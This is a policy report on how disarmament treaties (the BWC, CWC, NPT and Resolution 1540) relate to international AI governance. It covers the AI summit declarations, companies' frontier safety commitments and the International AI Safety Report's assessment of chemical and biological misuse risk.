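# AI and weapons of mass destruction: how disarmament diplomacy and international AI governance meet

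## The weapons treaties, the AI bodies and the risk between them

"Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is the United Nations' term for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and for any new weapon of comparable destructive effect. States have written rules against such weapons for a century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left countries free to make and store them, and later treaties went further. Most international institutions for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2023 or later. One of their concerns is that an AI system might help someone make or use a weapon that the older treaties ban.

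### The biological and chemical conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of WMD. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), summarises its fifteen articles, three of which matter most here. Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. Article III forbids parties to transfer them, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to acquire them. Article IV requires each party to take the national measures needed to prevent the acts listed in Article I on its territory or under its control. Article I does not mention use, but the parties interpret it as covering use. Their Seventh Review Conference, in 2011, reaffirmed that hostile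 use is "effectively a violation of Article I".

The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, and 190 had joined by the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The convention applies to terrorist groups and software companies only through the national laws that Article IV requires.

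Nobody routinely checks compliance with the BWC, which has no inspectorate or verification system. Its secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), is very small. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members holds a veto. The UN secretary-general can also send investigators, but only after a state alleges that someone has used biological or chemical weapons. Since 2023 a working group of the parties has tried to strengthen the convention. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, records that the group received 15 meeting days a year through 2026, with encouragement to finish before the end of 2025. The group did not finish by then. SIPRI reports that it had begun to draft concrete text when procedural deadlock stopped it from adopting a substantive final report.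 Also in 2025, the United States invited other countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help verify the BWC.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, is far more elaborate. According to NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts*, it forbids parties to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty bans. Parties must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons factories they have. Article VII applies the bans to people and companies indirectly, by requiring each government to prohibit the same acts on its territory and extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they commit them. The CWC has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not among them.

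The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Governments declare their weapons, their former weapons plants and the industrial sites that handle certain chemicals, which the treaty sorts into three lists called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals are subject to the strictest checks, with systematic on-site inspection and monitoring instruments. For Schedules 2 and 3, inspectors combine government data with plant visits. A party can also demand a challenge inspection of another party's site, and the OPCW can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons. Inspectors must work in the least intrusive way their task allows and protect confidential information. Decisions are easier to reach than under the BWC, whose meetings work by consensus. If CWC members still disagree after a 24-hour delay, they can settle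 most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

Inspections have not guaranteed compliance with weapons treaties, which depend on states to enforce them as well as to make the commitments. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes how both government and opposition forces repeatedly used chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war, while deadlock among the Security Council's permanent members weakened the response.

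### The general purpose criterion

Both conventions define what they ban by purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. In the CWC's version, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities fit such a purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin and however anyone makes it. The treaty then lists the purposes it does not prohibit:

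- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

Article I of the BWC applies the same idea to microbial and other biological agents and to toxins. It bans them, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no justification for protective, prophylactic (disease-preventing) or other peaceful purposes.

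Chlorine shows how the criterion works. Chlorine that a waterworks buys to disinfect drinking water, in amounts that suit the size of the town, is not a weapon. If someone acquires the same gas to hurt people, it is legally a chemical weapon, although chlorine appears in none of the three schedules. The Trench's *What is a CW*, an explanatory page from a disarmament website, adds that the treaty takes this approach to cover future chemicals as well as known ones. The annex containing the schedules, reproduced in OPCW (2019), states that they identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons.

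This is why the ban covers agents designed with AI. Suppose a program proposes a molecule that no chemist has ever made, so no schedule lists it. As with the chlorine, its legality depends on what the holder intends it for and whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. A laboratory may lawfully make a little of it to study a possible medicine, but a laboratory that makes it to poison people is producing a chemical weapon, whether a person or a computer designed the structure. The BWC's parties took the same position at their 2016 review conference. According to UNODA's *Science and Technology*, they declared that Article I covers agents "naturally or artificially created or altered" and that it applies to relevant developments in other fields of science as well as in the life sciences.

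The criterion defines what is illegal but does not help anyone detect it. Routine chemical inspections rely heavily on the schedules, so a new compound can be prohibited yet largely escape inspection. Whether the BWC covers an AI model that could help design an agent, as opposed to the agent itself, is a separate question.

### The nuclear treaty and Resolution 1540

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bans nuclear weapons for all its parties except those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, these nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, or help other states acquire them. The other parties promise not to receive or make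 them. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify only part of this bargain. Article III safeguards apply to the parties without nuclear weapons and track their nuclear material to confirm that none is diverted from peaceful uses to bombs. The treaty sets up no inspections to verify the disarmament promise, and it does not govern how a nuclear-armed state commands the weapons it already has.

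All three treaties bind only the states that join them, and their main prohibitions concern what states do. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) addresses non-State actors, which it defines as individuals or entities not acting under the lawful authority of any state. Governments must not support such actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid these actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use the weapons, or to help others try. They must also control related materials at home through accounting, physical protection, border policing and export controls. These materials include equipment and technology covered by the treaties or by national control lists.

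Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states that have not joined the treaties. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains that the Security Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had declared proliferation a threat to international peace. The means of checking compliance are limited. A committee of Council members collects governments' reports on what they have done and reports to the Council, but it has no inspectors. The committee began with a two-year mandate, which the Council has since extended to 30 November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

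### The institutions for AI

AI governance has no body like the OPCW. Summits, national institutes, companies and two new UN bodies share the work, and none of them administers a treaty.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and have since been held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They can produce declarations and voluntary pledges from governments and companies, but these are not legally binding.

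AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have changed their names. They can test a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release, and advise their governments, but they generally depend on the developer's cooperation and cannot forbid a release.

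Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They have the most direct control over these models because they can run dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can help someone cause a specified serious harm), add safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold they have set, or keep it off the market.

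In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two civilian bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together to discuss it, but their mandate excludes military uses.

### How AI could bear on chemical and biological weapons

The most familiar worry is that general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could advise people who lack training. In a chapter on chemical weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), Marc-Michael Blum expects the threat from non-state actors to involve a system that gives instructions and acts as a "guiding hand". He also shows why instructions may not be enough. The Islamic State had money, territory and people, but the sulfur mustard it produced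 was of poor quality and it had little success in using it. In Germany in 2018, a supporter of the group with no laboratory experience made small amounts of the toxin ricin with guidance from contacts on a messaging service. An AI system might have given him similar guidance. Police arrested him before he could attack anyone, and Blum doubts that the device he planned would have worked. Any estimate of "uplift" (the success a model adds, compared with other sources of help) therefore has to cover both making a toxic substance and turning it into a weapon.

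When Blum wrote in January 2025, developers' published tests had concentrated on biology. OpenAI had justified that choice in September 2024 by arguing that biological weapons had the lowest barriers to entry of the catastrophic risks in this field. Blum thinks this is probably wrong, since chemical weapons are the class of WMD that attackers have used most often in recent years. He knew of no public study designed to assess AI and chemical weapons, and no real case from which to judge the danger. His assessment is of little use for judging later models.

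Researchers train biological design tools on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences. Unlike chatbots, which give advice, these tools return predictions or new designs. A user needs expertise to judge the output and a laboratory to do anything with it. Similar tools exist for chemistry. In a much-cited experiment, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, working with the Swiss Spiez Laboratory and King's College London, took a model it normally used to find drugs of low toxicity and had it look for highly toxic molecules. The model produced 40,000 candidates, some with a predicted toxicity above that of a known nerve agent. The team withheld the list for security reasons.

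The experiment's candidate molecules existed only on a computer, and people disagree about what it proves. The investor Vijay Pande objected that toxic molecules are easy to find, which is partly why drug design is hard. Blum answers that a weapon needs both extreme toxicity and suitable physical properties, and that the Cold War powers produced and stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities. His answer does not rebut another objection, which Reinhold and colleagues also report, that existing agents are already toxic enough, so a group with few resources would gain little from inventing, making and testing a new one.

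States, by contrast, have the scientists and the secrecy to make use of such designs. A government could hide a weapons programme behind companies that appear to use AI for drug development, and export officials would see only innocent-looking transfers. Reinhold and colleagues expect small programmes, for assassination or sabotage, to be the hardest to find. The CWC's inspections work best on large programmes, which need special munitions, storage and trained troops. Reinhold and colleagues also expect interest in less lethal irritants and incapacitants, whose development a state could pass off as work on riot control or medicine, both of which the convention permits. A state that does any of this for a chemical weapons programme violates the CWC, whether or not it uses AI. For individuals and groups, prevention depends on the national laws that the two conventions and Resolution 1540 require.

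### Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

Two other subjects are often discussed as part of AI and weapons. The first is AI in nuclear command, control and communications. This term covers the people, procedures and systems a state uses to warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit orders. Here the weapons already exist and their owners are known. According to Reinhold and colleagues, AI could improve intelligence and situational awareness, but an unreliable or hacked system could also contribute to catastrophic escalation. The remedy under discussion is human control over the launch decision, which has little to do with keeping knowledge from people who want to poison others.

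Autonomous weapons can select and engage targets without further human input. Most of the debate about them concerns conventional arms, such as drones. It focuses on the laws of war, particularly whether a commander can predict what the system will do and how a state should review a new weapon before using it. An autonomous drone that carries explosives is not a WMD. If it carried a nerve agent, the CWC would ban the agent and any device specifically designed to release it, whether a person or the system chose the target.

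### Main events, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Forum | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | BWC | The working group on strengthening the convention starts to meet |
| July 2023 | Security Council | The Council holds its first formal meeting on AI |
| November 2023 | AI summits | Governments meet at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | AI summits | In Seoul, leading developers make voluntary safety commitments |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The two presidents affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
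| December 2024 | General Assembly | The Assembly adopts its first resolution on AI in the military domain |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report | Experts publish the first full edition of this review of evidence, which the Bletchley summit commissioned |
| February 2025 | AI summits | Governments meet in Paris |
| August 2025 | General Assembly | The Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue |
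| Autumn 2025 | First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee | The United States invites states to join its AI verification initiative for the BWC |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | The Assembly adopts a resolution on AI in nuclear command |
| December 2025 | BWC | The working group and the annual meeting of parties end in deadlock |
| February 2026 | AI summits | Governments meet in New Delhi; the second International AI Safety Report appears the same month |
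| July 2026 | Global Dialogue | Date set by the Assembly for the first session, in Geneva |
| End of 2026 | BWC | The working group's original allotment of meeting time runs out |

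## What the AI summits have said about chemical and biological weapons

Governments issued five main declarations and statements at the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. Only one, which ministers signed in Seoul in May 2024, mentions chemical and biological weapons. It is also the only one that refers to the treaties against those weapons.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

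Britain called the first AI summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the summit's declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the United States and China as participants, but not Russia.

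The signatories worried that people might misuse frontier models or lose control of them. They were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and thought the harm could be catastrophic, whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration does not mention weapons or chemistry, and "biotechnology" is broad enough to cover a laboratory accident as well as an attack. The signatories also promised several times to work through "existing international fora", which could include the meetings of the weapons treaties, but they did not name any forum.

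On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed how to test models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not in this group. The summit also led to an expert report on AI risks, where much of the technical discussion of biological and chemical misuse has since taken place.

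### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, which produced two government texts in two days. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). It contains nothing on biology, chemistry or weapons. Its most practical part concerns AI safety institutes, and the leaders annexed a pledge to coordinate research, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024).

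The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further in paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state actors with the "development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with the means of delivering them. They also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the CWC, the BWC, Resolution 1540 and human rights law.

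The paragraph's description of the danger closely follows Resolution 1540. Both deal with non-state actors and means of delivery, so a government that used AI in its own weapons programme would fall outside the paragraph. It also omits nuclear and radiological weapons. The ministers promised to respect the treaties only "in accordance with each state's obligations", which left their existing duties unchanged. Israel, for example, could sign although it has never joined the CWC. The ministers gave no task to the OPCW, the BWC's secretariat or the committee that oversees Resolution 1540. They stressed the importance of "multilateral discussion" of AI safety but did not choose a forum for it.

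The ministers' plan for thresholds had more practical promise. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to define which capabilities could make a frontier model severely dangerous, and the level at which the risk would be severe unless mitigated. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and mentioned biological and chemical weapons in its opening summary. The headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* made the plan sound firmer than the ministers' own language did.

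Shared thresholds would still have given governments a common standard they lacked. If they had agreed how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, safety institutes in Japan and Britain could have judged different companies' models in the same way.

The UK government noted that China attended in person and joined the discussion of AI safety. However, China did not sign the ministerial statement, as the law firm Freshfields pointed out. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the statement either.

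Five months later, South Korea, the summit's host, raised the subject in a disarmament body, the OPCW's Executive Council. In *Statement by Ms. Hyejeong Ahn*, Ahn (2024) told the Council that AI and other advances could help governments carry out the CWC, but that someone could also exploit them to bring chemical weapons back into use. She welcomed the Council's decision to put emerging technologies on its agenda. South Korea spoke as an individual member of the OPCW, not on behalf of the summit.

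### How the company commitments work

While the ministers planned common thresholds, 16 companies promised to set their own. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the promises under three outcomes that companies should achieve. Press accounts at the time set out how a company was meant to proceed:

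1. It assesses the risks of a model throughout the model's life.
2. It decides at what point a severe risk would be intolerable if nobody reduced it. This is the threshold.
3. It explains how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep the model below the threshold.
4. It does not develop or deploy the model if the safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough.

Companies also agreed that, by the summit in France, each would have published a safety framework explaining how it would measure these risks.

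Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its framework might set the threshold at substantial help to a person with basic laboratory training, and the developer would test the model against that threshold before release. If the model fell well short, the developer could release it. If the model reached the threshold, the developer would add safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests, and decide whether they were enough. A rival with a stricter definition or a harder test might withhold an equally capable model, and both companies would have kept their promise.

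Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* described a pledge not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot "sufficiently" mitigate the risk. Each company sets its own threshold, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards work, although it may ask a safety institute or another outsider to help. The commitments are a public promise rather than a treaty, and they create no inspectorate like the OPCW.

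Developers' thresholds measure what a model could enable any user to do, because a developer cannot know the intentions of millions of future users. The general purpose criterion in the treaties depends on intent. A model can therefore cross its developer's threshold when nobody has violated a weapons treaty. A terrorist can also violate national law using a model that every developer considers safe.

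Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, the United Arab Emirates' G42, South Korea's Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Zhipu.ai's signature extended the commitments to a company in China, although the Chinese government did not join the ministerial statement. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The total reached 20, including the chipmaker Nvidia, if a web page copied on the aggregator Longterm Wiki is accurate. It is unclear how many signatories published a framework by the deadline, and a count would reveal little about how strict their thresholds were.

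### Paris and New Delhi

The threshold proposals were due by the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's statement does not include the proposals or mention the plan for them, and it does not mention biology, chemistry or weapons. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise further work on transparency and on AI's risks to information integrity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They mention humanitarian law and human rights law but none of the weapons agreements that ministers had listed nine months earlier.

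Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement contains no thresholds, but its signatories include 21 of the 27 countries that had supported them in the Seoul ministerial statement. The United States and Britain refused to sign, ThePrint reported.

The statement opens with a note, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), that limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The note would rule out military AI and, probably, a state's secret weapons programme. It does not explain why the statement omits chemical and biological weapons, because a person who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a poison is misusing a civilian product, and the Seoul ministers had covered that case.

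In New Delhi a year later, governments covered seven themes, including skills, energy, economic growth and access to computing. They came closest to addressing chemical and biological weapons when they said that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Alongside this, they supported voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of technical tools, the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration's passage on science calls for removing barriers to AI research infrastructure but includes no caution about biological design tools, although one would have fit naturally there.

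The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact had 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026 and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, but not Pakistan, Nigeria or South Africa.

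| Text | Signatories | Notable absences | Closest words on biology, chemistry or weapons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Russia | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | Work on safety testing by a smaller group; the expert report |
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, India | None | An annexed pledge to cooperate on AI safety science |
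| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later about 20 | Nvidia, until it joined later | "Severe risks", for which each company sets its thresholds | Companies were to publish frameworks; the number that met the deadline is unclear |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Russia | "chemical or biological weapons"; the CWC, the BWC and Resolution 1540 | A plan for shared thresholds, missing from later declarations |
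| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain, Russia | None | The General Assembly created the UN's AI panel and dialogue, which the signatories had supported |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa | "potential security aspects" | Switzerland scheduled the next summit for June 2027 |

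### Why the subject receded

The change shows in the summits' names, from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" to France's "AI Action Summit" and India's "AI Impact Summit". The turning point was Seoul, where the hosts gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. For the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months mapping AI governance. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described a deliberately broad approach that ran from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

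People who think the summits lost focus can point to the thresholds. Ministers set themselves a deadline for this work, and their successors neither finished it publicly nor explained why. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week in New Delhi as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Members of the Swiss parliament from all six political groups have since made a similar complaint. They want the next summit to deal with extreme risks and to produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*.

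Governments that favoured the broader agenda also had good reasons for it. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so their ministers have little to decide in a debate about those companies' safety thresholds. Their hospitals, schools and farms might benefit from AI, and their governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers. Fortune reported hopes that the New Delhi summit would help middle powers keep AI's benefits from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese companies. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, and one outcome was a voluntary charter on affordable access to basic AI resources. Fewer countries would probably have come if the summit had returned to the Bletchley agenda. Safety institutes and developers could also continue testing models for weapons risks even if a declaration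 didn't mention them.

These reasons justify spending more time on development and access, but they do not explain why the subject of weapons had to be dropped. The Seoul statement covered it in one paragraph and still had whole sections on innovation and inclusivity, including help for developing countries. The wider membership strengthens the case for such a paragraph, because Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whether or not it has an AI industry.

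Disagreement among the signatories may explain the omission of weapons better than lack of space does. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, where the texts do not mention weapons, but did not join the one statement that does. This does not show that China objected to the paragraph on weapons, because the same statement contained the plan for thresholds and passages on external evaluation. The leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration without China also left weapons out. The effect of having many signatories is clearer, since any wording that the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all accept is likely to be general. Fortune reported that a declaration expected on a Friday came out late on Saturday, endorsed by both the United States and China.

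### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, offered to host it while he was in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities in *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, which are AI as a source of prosperity for all and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss Federal Council put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the government's objectives, according to its *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

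Switzerland mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend the AI summit, not heads of state or government. The minister Albert Rösti argues that this will make discussions more concrete. Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) reported that he also hopes to attract AI companies to the country. The budget is six million francs. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that the goal is a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in 2028. Rösti made these remarks in September 2026, days after the heads of several technology companies called for slower AI development. He welcomed their caution but still wanted as little regulation as possible.

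The Swiss members of parliament are pressing for more resources and an explicit target for the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, argued in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that extreme AI risks need an international basis like those that exist for nuclear energy, major banks and dangerous chemical or biological substances. He would like a Swiss cybersecurity institute to test AI as independently as the Spiez Laboratory tests such substances. The government supports the motion he and his colleagues introduced. Andrey uses chemical and biological controls as a model for AI governance but does not propose that the treaty bodies take part in the summit.

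The organisers have not announced a role for disarmament bodies either. Switzerland's general invitation to international organisations could cover the OPCW or UNODA. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider listed forums on which the summit could build, including the Internet Governance Forum, the OECD, UNESCO and the earlier AI summits, but no disarmament body. The AI for Good conference of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, will run back to back with the summit, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) records that participants at a preparatory roundtable emphasised Switzerland's ability to bring parties together and its strength in practical governance. Contact with disarmament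 officials would be easy to arrange, since the BWC's secretariat works in Geneva and the convention's members meet there.

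## How the International AI Safety Report assesses chemical and biological misuse

The International AI Safety Report, which governments launched at Bletchley, is an expert review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause. The summit declarations stopped mentioning weapons after Seoul, but both full editions of the report, from January 2025 and February 2026, cover biological and chemical weapons. The second edition cites a model that beat most specialists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It was still unclear how much closer such a model brings an attacker to a working weapon.

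### Who writes it

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, according to the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). His team released an interim version in May 2024, before the first full edition, and two shorter updates in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and their risks, and the November one, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) also published, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's separate scientific panel on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

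Under the UK government's procedures for the first edition, the chair appointed the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, who had full discretion over the content. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, serve as the secretariat. The UK government (2025) says Britain will keep providing a secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

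Governments take part through an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member for the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl 2026). The United States is not among the 29, although a lawyer from its Commerce Department was on the panel in July 2025. Panel members give technical feedback on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with it. The 2026 edition also had industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own test results supply much of the evidence on weapons. The writers mark references from AI companies with an asterisk so readers can see how often the report relies on them.

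The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies. It can explain that screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to obtain material for a biological weapon, but it does not urge governments to require screening. Where experts disagree, the report's procedures require its writers to explain why and allow them to record dissent. These rules probably make it easier for China, Israel and Saudi Arabia to nominate people to the same panel. They also mean that a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, receives a summary of the science without policy proposals.

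### What each edition claims

Bengio's team found in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that general-purpose AI was "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons for both novices and experts. Language models had improved substantially since May 2024 on tests of weapons-related expertise, and AI had also become better at designing proteins. The effect outside such tests was unclear. Key evidence about attackers and about the safety tests themselves was confidential, and direct experiments were often too dangerous to run.

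The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, was more tentative in one respect. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI systems "could soon assist" people to develop biological weapons, and called the evidence limited and contested. They reported a new result in which a language model did better than 94% of the specialists who took a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. They also described AI "co-scientists" that can propose hypotheses and design experiments, and laboratories that run automated experiments for remote customers. Both might reduce the skill that a weapons project needs. However, many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. The update has a section on biological risk but none on chemical weapons.

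By February 2026, AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models can supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain by working in a laboratory. They call the evidence on whether this helps anyone in practice "mixed". Earlier experiments found little or no benefit, but they had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. A newer experiment found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks standing in for the steps towards a biological weapon. Anthropic ran that experiment on its own model.

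Chemical weapons still received less testing than biological ones, a gap Blum had complained about in January 2025. The second edition's main example of AI designing toxic chemicals is the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals experiment.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Several major developers released models in 2025 with stronger safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report lists this among the main developments since its first edition. OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" of the danger.

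"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than it may sound. If a model fails a virology exam badly, its developer can argue that it knows too little to teach anyone. If the model scores as well as an expert, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the score does not prove that a novice could use the answers. The novice would still need equipment, materials and enough skill to carry out the procedure. The developers' decisions therefore show only that they could no longer rely on an easy argument for safety, not that anyone had observed a novice coming close to a weapon.

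Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine, and have to judge how well these represent the real task. Developers also withhold some results because a detailed account of what a model did well could help an attacker, which leaves outsiders to trust the company's summary. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

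### Biological design tools

Anyone can count specialised AI tools and check whether they are available to download. The International AI Safety Report cites Webster and colleagues (2025), who rated 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools had high potential for misuse and were fully open source. Another survey, of 375 biological AI tools, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

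These figures are a better guide to how accessible the tools are than to how dangerous they are. Accessibility counted towards the misuse rating, so the large share of open tools partly reflects the method. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) also ranks tools by combining what they can do, who can get them and how serious the consequences could be. It presents the ranking as a heuristic for governance, not a validated score.

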